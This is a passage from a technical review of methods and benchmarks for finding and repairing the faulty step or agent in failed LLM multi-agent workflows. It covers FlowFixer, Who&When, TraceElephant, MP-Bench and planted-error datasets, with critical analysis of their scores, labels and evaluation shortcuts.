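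1. FlowFixer converts the trace into a standard list of nodes, each with its type, input, output, status and settings. This lets it handle logs from different platforms in the same way.
2. A language model reads each node's settings, its connections and the overall task, then writes assertions about the node. Some concern existence (the itinerary must not be empty), some concern order (the itinerary node must run after the travel-guide node), and some concern meaning (the plan must stay within the user's budget).
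3. The program compares the assertions with what happened and gives each node a suspicion score. The score rises with the share of violated assertions and is higher for nodes early in the workflow, since their mistakes can affect more of the later ones.
4. The model chooses a root cause for the suspected node from the taxonomy.
5. The model writes a patch using five kinds of edit: insert, remove, replace, append and swap. The root cause limits which repairs it considers.
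6. FlowFixer first checks the patch without running the workflow, then runs the modified workflow on the original test inputs. If the patch fails, FlowFixer tries another patch or returns to the diagnosis.

In one example, a workflow plans a summer trip to Iceland but suggests activities unsuitable for summer and leaves out hotels. FlowFixer's assertions require the node that divides up the task to preserve the travel dates and create a subtask for hotels, but the node does neither. FlowFixer traces the failure to a prompt that lacks instructions to keep such constraints, and adds them.

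The assertions are the model's guesses about what a node ought to do. In another workflow, a later node might be responsible for hotels, and an assertion requiring hotels from the earlier node would make that node look faulty when it was correct. FlowFixer therefore depends on how accurate these guesses are, although a wrong guess will often lead to a patch that fails when the workflow runs.

The check before running catches simpler mistakes. A product-question workflow crashed on long or badly formatted inputs, so FlowFixer added a validation node. Its first patch left the next node connected to the start, so inputs could bypass validation. FlowFixer rejected this patch without running it and put the validation node between the two. Across the experiments, 99.7% of the patches the check rejected would have failed, and it caught 84.6% of all bad patches. Those it missed mostly involved weak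 models or outside tools, whose behaviour is visible only in a real run.

### FlowFixer's results

Ma, Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to test FlowFixer on AgentFail's 307 failures and 136 new ones from n8n. They compared it with SWE-agent and RepairAgent, which repair ordinary program code, and with ReCreate, GEPA, Scope and SelfHeal, which improve or repair agents. AgentFixer is another diagnostic tool.

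The paper scores root causes only on the cases where the method found the right node. The last column shows the product of the node and root-cause scores, which is approximately the share of all failures for which the method got both right.

| Method | Failures repaired | Right node | Right cause, if the node is right | Node and cause both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 43.7% | 51.9% | 49.1% | 25% |
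| RepairAgent | 51.2% | 64.4% | 61.7% | 40% |
| ReCreate | 59.4% | 70.9% | 69.8% | 49% |
| GEPA | 58.8% | 69.6% | 68.3% | 48% |
| Scope | 52.9% | 71.3% | 72.6% | 52% |
| SelfHeal | 55.4% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 48% |
| AgentFixer | – | 66.8% | 62.1% | 41% |
| FlowFixer | 71.3% | 84.4% | 87.9% | 74% |

FlowFixer is clearly ahead of all of these, but its lead over DoVer, which debugs by editing messages and rerunning the agents, is much smaller. DoVer found the right node in 79.6% of the 443 cases, about 21 fewer failures than FlowFixer. FlowFixer did this without rerunning the workflow for each suspected fault, and a complete repair used about 17,000 tokens on average, compared with 38,000 for SWE-agent.

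A successful repair does not prove that the diagnosis was right. SWE-agent repaired 43.7% of the failures but correctly identified both the node and the cause in only about 25%, so it must have repaired at least 18% of the failures with a wrong or incomplete diagnosis. In those cases, it may have fixed the right defect but labelled it differently, compensated for the defect elsewhere, or succeeded by chance on a rerun.

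Luck may have helped FlowFixer too, since it keeps trying until a patch passes or its attempts run out. If a useless patch had a one in five chance of passing each time, it would pass at least once in three attempts 49% of the time. Ma, Wang and colleagues repeated the whole process three times for each case and averaged the results, which makes the score more stable but does not remove the advantage of retrying. They also don't report how often FlowFixer's patches broke inputs that had passed before, so its 71.3% cannot be compared with the 66.8% that the guided repair team achieved while breaking 2.8% of passing inputs.

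### How much depends on familiar workflows

FlowFixer keeps an "experience pool", a memory of its earlier diagnoses and repairs. One part records attempts on the current failure, and another holds lessons from previous failures. The researchers removed the pool and other components in turn.

| Version of FlowFixer | Failures repaired | Right node | Right cause, if the node is right |
|---|---|---|---|
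| Complete | 71.3% | 84.4% | 87.9% |
| Without the taxonomy | 53.5% | 80.2% | 54.4% |
| Without the symbolic traces and assertions | 47.0% | 59.8% | 58.3% |
| Without lessons from earlier failures | 48.4% | 62.5% | 70.9% |
| Without the whole experience pool | 41.7% | 55.1% | 61.4% |

Removing FlowFixer's memory pool reduced its repair performance more than removing the assertions, which are the paper's main idea. Without the pool, FlowFixer repaired fewer failures than any of the six other repair tools, including SWE-agent.

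AgentFail's 307 cases come from only ten workflows, so the lessons in FlowFixer's memory from one failure will often concern the same nodes and prompts as the next. The evaluation had no held-out workflows, so FlowFixer's score for the first failure of a new workflow could be much closer to 41.7% than to 71.3%. The memory is still reasonable for a tool used on one company's workflows, where a planning node that has caused five failures is a sensible suspect in the sixth.

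The taxonomy has a similar advantage. Ma and colleagues derived their 16 causes from the AgentFail cases, then measured how much the list helped models label those same cases. FlowFixer's list draws on several earlier studies, but AgentFail is one of them and also supplies 69% of the test cases. Removing the taxonomy lowered the score for naming the cause from 87.9% to 54.4% but hardly changed the score for finding the node, as one would expect if the list helps mainly by showing the model which labels the annotators used.

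The 136 n8n failures could have tested the taxonomy more fairly, because n8n was not one of the platforms used to build it. Ma, Wang and colleagues labelled these failures by the same procedure but merged the results with AgentFail's, saying that the methods performed similarly on both sets. Reporting separate scores for the n8n failures, and counting any that fitted none of the existing causes, would show whether the taxonomy works beyond Dify and Coze.

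## Benchmarks in which experts name the responsible agent and step

AgentFail's annotators named the defect behind each failure. In most other datasets, experts name only the responsible agent and step, and researchers score attribution methods by how often they match the experts' answers. The main ones labelled by people are Who&When, TraceElephant and MP-Bench. To support their argument that a failure can have several reasonable explanations, In and colleagues built MP-Bench. All three use research systems, not workflows from low-code platforms.

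| | Who&When | TraceElephant | MP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 184 | 220 | 289 |
| Systems | CaptainAgent, Magentic-One | CaptainAgent, Magentic-One, SWE-Agent | CaptainAgent, Magentic-One |
| Contents of the log | Outputs | Inputs, outputs, settings and code | Outputs |
| Label | One agent and one step | One agent and one step | Every faulty step |

### How experts labelled Who&When

The 184 failed runs come from 127 systems, but CaptainAgent alone assembled 126 of them, a new team for each task. Magentic-One, the remaining system, produced the other 58 runs. The tasks are questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, and most require web research.

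Zhang and colleagues had three experts label the runs in three rounds:

1. The experts divided the logs equally. For each log, one expert named the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason, and noted any doubt.
2. All three discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed.
3. Each expert checked labels made by another, and they discussed any that looked wrong.

The experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on this, or about 27 minutes per log. Reading the log was often not enough. If a browsing agent failed to find a fact, for example, the annotator had to visit the same pages to see whether the fact was there.

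The experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. It is unclear how often they would have agreed on the rest, because only one person labelled each log before the discussions. The third round could catch confident mistakes, but the checker could see the first expert's answer and may have accepted it because it was plausible.

The written guideline also required annotators to "allow for some subjectivity" and to pick an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake. They would still have to name a responsible agent for a run that failed because no website had the answer.

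### Scores in 2025

The headline results in Zhang and colleagues' paper are 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, but no single method achieved both. The first comes from showing GPT-4o the whole log and the second from having it read step by step. Each is an unweighted average of four results, for CaptainAgent's short logs and Magentic-One's long ones, with and without the reference answer. Each cell in the table gives the percentage with the reference answer, then the percentage without it.

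| Method | Agent, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, short logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 54.3 / 51.1 | 55.2 / 53.4 | 12.5 / 13.5 | 5.3 / 3.5 |
| Step by step | 35.2 / 26.0 | 34.5 / 32.8 | 25.5 / 15.3 | 7.0 / 8.8 |
| Binary search | 44.1 / 30.1 | 51.7 / 36.2 | 24.0 / 16.6 | 6.9 / 6.9 |

The average of 14.2% does not show the large difference between short and long logs. Two of the six step scores were slightly lower with the reference answer and one did not change, although Zhang and colleagues state that it helped in every case.

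On the long logs, allowing answers within five steps of the label raised the whole-log score to 43.1%, but a tolerance this wide makes chance matches common. In a log of 32 steps, about the median length, two steps picked at random are within five of each other 31% of the time.

The published random baseline for short logs, 19.06%, looks too high. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* reports that these logs have five to ten steps and average nine. A uniform guess should therefore find the labelled step about 12% of the time. On that basis, GPT-4o reading the whole log did about as well as guessing on the short logs, rather than worse.

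A rule that ignores the content of the log can do better than a random guess. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the first step is right 16% of the time on the short logs. On the long logs, always naming the last step is right 12% of the time, which is better than any of the three GPT-4o methods. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did slightly better than the last-step rule, at 13.8%. Published step scores on the short logs range from 12.5% to 51.6%, so some methods do worse than the first-step rule, while the best is right about three times as often.

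### Scores in October 2026

Much newer models do far better on Who&When without any special method. *A Mechanistic Study* reports these results from direct prompting:

| Model | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
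| Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The study does not state the size of its test set, but every score matches a whole number of runs out of 63 short logs or 28 long ones, about half of each group. The best step scores are 33 out of 63 on the short logs (95% confidence interval roughly 40–64%) and 11 out of 28 on the long ones (roughly 24–58%). The test has too few runs to rank these five models, and Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 differ by only one run on the long logs.

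The improvement since 2025 is too large to be due to chance in the sample. On long logs, GPT-4o found at most 8.8% of the labelled steps with any of the three basic methods and 12.3% when Zhang and colleagues combined two of them, while the new models found 25% to 39%. The small open models in the same study, with up to 7 billion parameters, scored between 0% and 11% on long logs, although the study describes the new models as only modestly better. However, Who&When has been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen some of its labels in training.

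Finding the agent is now much easier than finding the step. Opus 5 identified the labelled agent in 23 of the 28 long runs but the labelled step in only 10, so a developer would often still have to check many of that agent's actions.

### Crashes and doubtful labels in Who&When

Some of the Who&When labels are doubtful, so no method can be expected to match them all. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that a text search of all 184 logs found 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs ending in a crash after the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. In 25 of these runs, the program running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. In 21 of those 25, the agent labeled as responsible is not the orchestrator.

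Those 21 labels may still be correct, since an agent may have sent the run off course long before the crash. But correcting that agent's mistake might not have made the run succeed, because the filter could still have stopped it. A method that identified the crash as the cause would get no credit for these runs.

The researchers also had a language model reread 88 Who&When runs and mark where each error began. Its answer matched the labelled step in 40 runs, came earlier in 37 and later in 11. Because the study looks for the origin of an error rather than its decisive step, only the later answers contradict the labels. In most of those 11 runs, the agents had corrected the labelled mistake, and a different mistake, which they had not corrected, caused the failure. The researchers checked all 11 by hand, but the study has no human labels for the other 77 runs.

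*DoVer* also reports uncertain labels, based on an independent review of some of the cases. Some logs contain several attempts at the task, each with a different strategy, and according to the paper, more than one step in these logs could reasonably be blamed.

### TraceElephant records what each agent received

To build TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues placed a small program between each system and its language model to relay and save every request and reply. Each record therefore contains the full input to every step as well as its output. It also includes the agents' prompts and tools, the system's code and an environment in which researchers can rerun the system.

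The researchers collected 380 runs, of which 220 failed: 85 from CaptainAgent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent, a single agent that fixes software. For SWE-Agent, the label names a part of the agent, such as its planning or tool use. The researchers repeated each task several times and counted each failed run separately, so the dataset has fewer than 220 independent problems. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reused the dataset but dropped records with missing or invalid step labels, which left 219.

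Three annotators worked in rounds much like those for Who&When. On their first, independent labels, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If every mismatch counts equally, an alpha of 0.64 means two annotators named different steps at most 36% of the time.

These figures are useful because they measure agreement on a single decisive step among people who could see the whole record. But Chen and colleagues write that they divided the runs evenly among the annotators, which would leave no overlap to measure. Some runs must have gone to more than one person, but the paper does not give the number.

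### What a missing input hides

A log of agents' outputs can make the wrong agent look responsible for a failure because it doesn't show what each agent received. For example, a search agent might report that a museum is closed on Mondays, and a planning agent might later schedule a Monday visit. If the system shortened the conversation before the planner's turn and cut the search agent's message, the planner would seem from the log to have ignored a warning it never saw. The fix would then belong in the part of the system that decides what each agent receives, because a better planning prompt would not prevent the mistake.

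A developer can distinguish these two explanations only by reading the planner's input. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the Who&When failures could not be reliably attributed from the outputs alone.

They used TraceElephant to measure the effect, hiding parts of the record from GPT-4o, which ran as an agent that could open any step. Metadata here means the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design.

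| Information available | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, inputs and metadata | 66% | 30% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Outputs and metadata | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The full record raised step accuracy by 13 percentage points, from 17% to 30%, or about 29 more correct answers out of 220. The 76% improvement in the paper's abstract is the relative gain, 13 divided by 17. In one passage, Chen and colleagues also say that hiding the information causes a 76% drop, but a fall from 30% to 17% is a 43% drop.

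The experts saw the inputs when they chose the labels, so a model given the same inputs was bound to agree with them more often. That doesn't undermine the result if the inputs led the experts to better answers, as they would in the museum example.

Chen and colleagues also point out that GPT-4o's output-only scores on TraceElephant are close to its scores on Who&When. With the whole log in one prompt, it named 16% of the responsible steps in TraceElephant, compared with 12.5% to 13.5% in Who&When. But the Who&When figures cover only short logs, and GPT-4o scored 3.5% to 5.3% on the long ones, so missing inputs are probably not the only reason for its poor results.

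Dify's traces include each node's input, so the full record is the more realistic test for that platform. But a developer investigating a live failure usually has no reference answer. With the full record, GPT-4o's step accuracy was 30.3% with a reference answer and 26.1% without one.

### Prompting methods and re-execution on TraceElephant

The three basic procedures ranked differently on TraceElephant than on Who&When, where step-by-step reading was best at finding the responsible step. On TraceElephant, GPT-4o with the reference answer found 28.1% of the steps when it read the whole log at once, 16.7% when it read step by step and 12.9% with binary search.

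Chen and colleagues suggest that the longer inputs in their traces overloaded the model in later rounds of step-by-step reading. Much of the difference comes from SWE-Agent, where the step-by-step method found 3 of 44 labelled steps and the whole-log method found 13. A coding agent often explores files that turn out to be irrelevant, and a method that stops at the first suspicious action may mistake one of these harmless steps for the error.

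Running the system again raised step accuracy slightly, from 30.3% to 33.3%. The method changed the input at each of up to three suspected steps and checked whether the agents behaved better over the next three steps. The scores for the individual systems correspond to two more correct answers in each, or six out of 220 in total, so the gain could be partly luck.

The main TraceElephant scores all come from GPT-4o. Newer models would probably score much higher, as they do on Who&When, but they would still have to guess any input missing from the log.

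### MP-Bench asks for every faulty step

MP-Bench, by In and colleagues, contains 169 runs from Magentic-One, with an average of 33 steps, and 120 from CaptainAgent, with an average of 8. The team hired three experts through the freelance platform Upwork, after interviews and a trial on sample logs. Each expert read all 289 runs independently, spending about 31 minutes on a long log and 14 on a short one. Together, the three experts spent 346 hours.

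The experts marked every step as correct or incorrect. For each incorrect step, they explained the fault and described what the agent should have done. The paper defines its task on failed runs, but according to the experts' guide, a run's final answer might be correct, so the dataset may include some successful runs.

Of the steps that at least one of the three experts blamed, all three blamed 16.2%, two blamed 27.8%, and only one blamed 56.1%. These shares imply that when one expert blamed a step, each of the others also blamed it about 48% of the time on average.

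That is low, but the figure leaves out steps that all three experts considered correct. In a log of 33 steps, they might agree that 25 were correct and differ only over some of the other eight. A chance-corrected measure such as alpha, calculated over all the steps, would also count their agreement on the 25.

The guide also told the experts to mark every occurrence of a repeated fault. If an agent reloads a page ten times and only one expert considers this a mistake, that one disagreement counts as ten steps in the 56.1%.

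### How MP-Bench scores a ranked list

MP-Bench ranks the steps in each run by the number of experts who blamed them. In and colleagues ran each model three times on a log and ranked the steps in the same way, by how many of the three runs named them. They then compared the two rankings using normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a measure from research on search engines. It gives more credit for putting the most widely blamed steps near the top:

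DCG = Σ *g*ᵢ / log₂(*i* + 1)

Here *i* is a position in the model's list and *g*ᵢ is the value of the step in that position. In the simpler of the paper's two versions, the value is proportional to the number of experts who blamed the step. Dividing the result by the DCG of a perfect ranking gives nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose the first expert blames steps 2, 4 and 7, the second blames 4 and 7, and the third blames 4 and 9. Step 4 is worth 3 points, step 7 is worth 2, and steps 2 and 9 are worth 1 each. A perfect list puts them in that order:

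3/1 + 2/1.58 + 1/2 + 1/2.32 = 5.19

A model returns steps 7, 4 and 12, in that order. No expert blamed step 12, so the list scores

2/1 + 3/1.58 + 0/2 = 3.89

The nDCG is 3.89 / 5.19, or 0.75. On a benchmark that accepted only step 4, the model's first choice would score zero. Even a list that ranked the useless step 12 first, followed by 4 and 7, would have an nDCG of 0.56.

The table gives the scores for the top five positions, using this version of the measure.

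| Model | Long logs | Short logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| o3-mini | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

On the short logs, o3-mini scored slightly below the random baseline, although In and colleagues write that every model scored far above it. The second version of the measure gives extra weight to steps that all three experts blamed. On long logs it lowers the models' scores to between 0.29 and 0.44, and the random baseline to 0.13.

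Combining different models helped more than running one model repeatedly. On the long logs, under the second version, combining three runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, while combining one run each of GPT-4.1, GPT-oss-120B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.50. Different models disagreed more than repeated runs of the same model did, so their combined list covered more of the steps the experts had blamed.

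MP-Bench also tests models' explanations, which the accuracy scores on the other two datasets don't measure. GPT-5.1, acting as judge, compared each model's explanations and proposed corrections with the experts' and gave average scores from 6.1 to 8.3 out of 10. It also graded its own answers, but two other judges ranked the models in nearly the same order. The scores are hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the score for a vague explanation that would suit almost any mistake.

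### Do single labels make models look worse than they are?

In and colleagues conclude that earlier findings of weak performance came largely from benchmark design. Their full paper goes further and attributes those findings to biased assumptions in the evaluations rather than a lack of ability in the models.

Their evidence does not establish this, because Who&When's annotators had to choose one decisive step, while MP-Bench's had to list every incorrect one. In the worked example above, the experts blamed four steps between them. All three blamed one step, two blamed another, and only one expert blamed each of the remaining two. This split of 25%, 25% and 50% is fairly close to MP-Bench's, yet all three experts might choose step 4 if they had to name the decisive mistake. Experts can also agree on every mistake but disagree about which one decided the outcome.

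The scores are not comparable either. nDCG gives partial credit, and a random ranking already scores 0.24 on the long logs, so an nDCG of 0.58 does not mean 58% accuracy. The MP-Bench models were also newer than GPT-4o and had three attempts at each log. A direct test would score the same answers with both measures.

The October 2026 results on Who&When are the strongest evidence against the claim that the labels were the main obstacle to higher scores. The dataset still has one label per run, but step scores on the long logs rose from at most about 14% for GPT-4o and o1 to between 25% and 39% for better models. The scores could not have risen so much if the claim were true, so much of the weakness in 2025 was in the models.

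Models still lose some points because each failure has only one accepted label. TraceElephant's alpha of 0.64 is better evidence of this than MP-Bench's percentages, because its annotators had to choose one step. Two of them agreed at least 64% of the time, and only slightly more often if chance agreement was rare. A model that matched one expert as often as another expert did would score around 65% and could look mediocre. GPT-4o scored far lower, at 30%, so disagreement among experts explains only part of its errors. The best score on Who&When's short logs, 52%, is much closer to 65%, although that dataset has no comparable agreement figure. As models improve, a growing share of their "errors" will be answers that a second expert might have accepted.

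### Between one step and every step

Some newer datasets use labels that allow for this uncertainty. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that carry out long web searches, annotators mark one critical step and a span of nearby steps that also count as acceptable. The span depends on the run, unlike the fixed tolerance of five steps in Who&When. It may be a single step if the mistake is obvious, or several if an agent drifts towards a false conclusion. A language model first suggests where the errors might be, and then only one annotator labels each run, so the dataset can't show whether a second expert would mark the same span.

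For *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators marked every step that contributed to a failure. If an agent repeated a search that had already failed, they marked every attempt after the first. This labeling suits failures that build up over many steps, but a developer with a long list of steps still has to decide which to repair first. MP-Bench's ranking helps with that decision, although the number of experts who notice a mistake doesn't measure how much damage it did.

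*Tracing Agentic Failure* also excludes runs that failed because of infrastructure errors. A similar rule might have removed many of the 26 crashed runs from Who&When. Excluding these runs makes sense when testing whether a method can find agents' mistakes. But people who maintain a Dify or n8n workflow also have to deal with infrastructure failures, and AgentFail reserves two of its 16 root causes for them.

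## Benchmarks made by planting errors

Expert labels are slow to produce. At the Who&When annotators' pace of about 27 minutes per log, labelling 9,500 runs would take more than 4,000 hours, and a second expert might still blame different steps. Some researchers therefore create failures by planting an error in a successful run and recording where they put it.

### The planting procedure

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, use this basic procedure:

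1. Run a multi-agent system on tasks with reference answers and keep the successful runs.
2. Choose a step in one of these runs and replace its action with a corrupted version.
3. Keep the earlier steps and let the agents continue from the corrupted action.
4. Discard the new run if it still succeeds, and keep it if it fails.
5. Label the failure with the corrupted step and the agent that acted there.

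The language model DeepSeek-R1 writes the corrupted actions. The program tries several randomly chosen steps in each run and stops at the first one that causes a failure.

Suppose the hotel agent in the earlier example had correctly reported €300, and a researcher changes this to €360. If the verifier opens the booking page and corrects the total, the run succeeds and the researcher discards it. If the verifier approves the wrong total, the researcher adds the run to the dataset and labels the hotel agent as the culprit. Under Chen and colleagues' role rule, though, the verifier would be to blame. A researcher who plants an error knows where it entered the run, but still has to choose a definition of blame.

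*Aegis*, a dataset by Kong, Zhang and colleagues (unrelated to the study of the same name that examined 142 failed traces), plants errors in two ways. A language model either alters the target agent's input, so that the agent itself makes the mistake, or replaces the agent's output with a faulty one. *Who&When Pro* (2026), a much larger successor to Who&When, exactly replays the steps before the error, then adds an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step to induce the mistake.

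A run that fails after being corrupted may have failed for another reason. Suppose a corruption causes a failure 40% of the time, and 10% of the remaining runs fail by chance. Then 46% of the corrupted runs fail (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1), and about one in eight of these failures has the wrong label. *Aegis* sets the agents' randomness setting to zero to reduce this risk, but Luan and colleagues' reruns showed that this does not make runs fully repeatable. A stronger check would continue each run several times from the same step without the corruption and use only runs that reliably succeed.

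Replaying the earlier steps can also go wrong. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) reran the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. Only 42 runs matched the originals in their printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random-number generator before every interaction raised this to 68. Most of the mismatches involved login-token expiry details and did not affect the final state, but a live agent might react to the changed text.

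Some researchers skip the live run. *StepFinder* (2026), an attribution method, trains on failures that a language model rewrote with a new line of reasoning and a new root cause. This takes less work than running the agents, but the later steps are the model's prediction of how the agents would have reacted.

### The datasets

*AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026) also avoids live runs. It generates correct traces from templates for ten fields, such as customer service and healthcare, then inserts one bug and its consequences.

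| Dataset | Failed runs | Planted errors | Label | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracerTraj, from *AgenTracer* | About 2,500 | Corrupted actions in coding, maths and general tasks | Agent and step | The corruption turns success into failure |
| *Aegis* | 9,533 | The 14 MAST modes, in one or more agents | Agents and modes, but no step | The altered run fails |
| *Who&When Pro* | 12,326, of which 6,257 are text only | 18 modes, one error per run | Agent, step and mode | The corruption turns success into failure |
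| *AgentTrace* | 550 | Five types of bug, one per run | Step | Removing the bug prevents the error |

TracerTraj also includes natural failures. For these, DeepSeek-R1 gets the failed run, any error messages and the reference answer. It proposes a small correction to the first step, and the system reruns from there. If the run still fails, the model tries the next step, continuing until a correction works. The model is supposed to correct only the local mistake without revealing the solution. But it has the answer, and even a small hint in its correction could make the run succeed when the original step contained no mistake.

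Automatic labels can be wrong in simpler ways too. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) checked 600 conversations from *Aegis* and found 417 cases in which a name in the label matched no agent in the conversation. In 275 of them, the name differed from an agent's name only in capital letters or spaces.

None of these datasets can show how often a type of fault occurs in use, because the researchers choose the proportions. Role confusion makes up 14% of Wang's bugs, whereas disobeying a role accounts for only 1.5% of the labels in MAST's observed runs. The same limit applies to AgentFail's experiment with 16 planted defects. Researchers also choose where the errors fall. In Chen and colleagues' natural failures, about half the responsible agents browsed websites, edited files or did other practical work, but a planted dataset will reproduce that pattern only if its makers build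 it in.

This control lets researchers test a diagnostic method on hundreds of examples of a rare fault, or move the same kind of fault around to see whether its position matters. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) varies the position, using versions of its data in which the errors cluster early, in the middle or late. If a method can't find planted errors of a certain type, developers have good reason to doubt that it will find natural ones. A high score is harder to interpret, because the method may be picking up signs of the planting.

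### A high score without reading the trace

Wang's diagnostic method, also called AgentTrace, uses the log to build a graph of which actions fed into which, then works backwards from the visible error and ranks the earlier actions. The ranking uses 17 simple features and no language model. Positional features, such as an action's distance from the visible error, account for 70% of the weight, and the structure of the graph accounts for 20%. Text features account for only 5% and cover little more than message length and the presence of words such as "error" or "maybe".

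| Method | Planted bug ranked first |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 9.1% |
| Text features only | 28.7% |
| Graph structure only | 34.5% |
| GPT-4 with the whole trace | 68.5% |
| Position features only | 87.3% |
| All features | 94.9% |

On this benchmark, a method can therefore find 87.3% of the bugs without using the text the agents wrote. Wang placed 60% of the bugs at steps 2 or 3, which makes early steps good guesses. This can't fully explain the score, since always naming the same step would be right at most 60% of the time. The method also has access to the point where the error became visible, which the templates may put at a regular distance from the bug. The published formula doesn't help explain the score, because it gives equal weight to an action's position counted from the start and from the end, so the two cancel out.

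Wang argues that position matters in real systems too, not only in the benchmark, because early planning decisions shape everything that follows. That is plausible, but on Who&When's natural failures, the first-step and last-step rules were right only 16% and 12% of the time. These rules are cruder than Wang's features, so the comparison is not exact. Wang leaves testing on real production traces to future work.

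A step's position is also a strong clue in *Who&When Pro*, although errors there tend to come late. Xu and Gao used a rule that always picks the last or second-to-last step, depending on the agent system. It was right on 51.4% of the 6,257 text runs and on 78.8% of those from the MathChat system.

The scoring can also reward an empty answer. *Aegis* uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of blamed agents that are in the label) with recall (the share of labelled agents that the method blames):

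F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On Xu and Gao's 600 conversations, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%, while blaming every agent, which would tell a developer nothing, scored 49.2%. When Xu and Gao counted only answers that named exactly the labelled agents, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and blaming every agent scored 1.5%.

### Signs of planting in the text

Planted errors are sometimes blunter than natural ones. In one of Wang's examples, a coding agent writes a single equals sign where Python needs two, and the program crashes with a syntax error. In *Who&When Pro*, an agent playing a game of household chores has to put a cellphone in a desk but decides to use a CD instead, reasoning that a cellphone is "functionally the same kind of small handheld media device".

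Xu and Gao tested how easy planted errors are to spot. They trained a simple classifier that scores each step by its words, without using the task or any other step. It found the labelled step from the agents' written reasoning in all 311 runs of the household game and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs from another system, smolagents. GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of the household runs. Some planted steps contained a stock phrase, such as "Repetitive loop", but the classifier still scored 98.4% after the researchers deleted these phrases and retrained it.

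In the household runs, the planting procedure also left the reasoning field empty in the steps after the planted error. Picking the last step with any reasoning therefore locates the error 99.7% of the time, without any analysis of the error itself.

Models trained on these labels came to depend on that clue. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models, which then scored 99.7% to 100%. When the researchers filled the empty fields with plausible reasoning and left the planted error unchanged, accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had not trained on the labels, dropped by about 4 and 9 points after the same change. A developer who chose a tool by its score on this benchmark could end up with one that fails when the logs look different.

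The planted errors may still be realistic despite these results. The mistakes may be clear enough for a careful reader to recognise them from the faulty steps alone. Xu and Gao's tests can't show whether the errors are recognisable for this reason or because the planting procedure left traces.

### Planted and natural failures side by side

AFTraj, a dataset with both kinds of failure, allows a more direct comparison. Xu and Gao report these scores for naming the first faulty turn:

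| Method | 108 planted failures | 55 natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using only the current turn's words | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Classifier using a small model's internal activity | 77.8% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% |

The trained classifiers do far better on the planted failures, while GPT-4.1 does slightly better on the natural ones. The overall ranking therefore depends on the share of planted failures. The classifier in the second row leads overall only if that share is above 63%, and in this test it is 66%.

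Differences between the tasks explain part of this gap. All the coding failures in AFTraj are planted, and most of the natural failures come from tasks that require tools. Among the 68 failures on tool-using tasks, the word classifier's gap shrank from 45.7 points to 12.5, which could be due to chance. But in a set of 468 such failures, the words of a turn helped to locate planted errors but not natural ones. Xu and Gao compared a word classifier with one that used only the turn's role, length, position and format. The word classifier scored 64.2% on planted errors, compared with 44.6% for the other classifier, and 58.1% on natural ones, compared with 63.1%. This is the best evidence so far that planted errors have recognisable wording.

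In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the same method separately on each benchmark's labels. It found 90.86% of the planted error steps in *Who&When Pro* and 27.06% of the natural ones in TraceElephant. Whether the errors were planted or natural may account for only part of this difference, because the *Who&When Pro* runs average 6 candidate steps, compared with 27 in TraceElephant, and the method had nearly 29 times as many labelled runs to learn from in *Who&When Pro*.

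Planted datasets can be too easy simply because their traces are short. Wang's traces have at most 15 steps. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) contains 1,140 natural failures labelled by people, and half of its root causes come at least 48 steps before the end of the run. The methods tested on it identified fewer than a quarter of the root causes exactly.

### Training on planted errors and testing on natural ones

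Training a model on planted errors should improve its performance on natural ones if the two are similar enough. Kong, Zhang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three models on *Aegis*. The table gives the models' F1 scores for naming the responsible agents before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Planted test, before | Planted test, after | Who&When, before | Who&When, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
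| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.6% | 60.0% | 40.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.8% | 76.5% | 49.9% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.3% | 64.8% | 27.8% | 45.5% |

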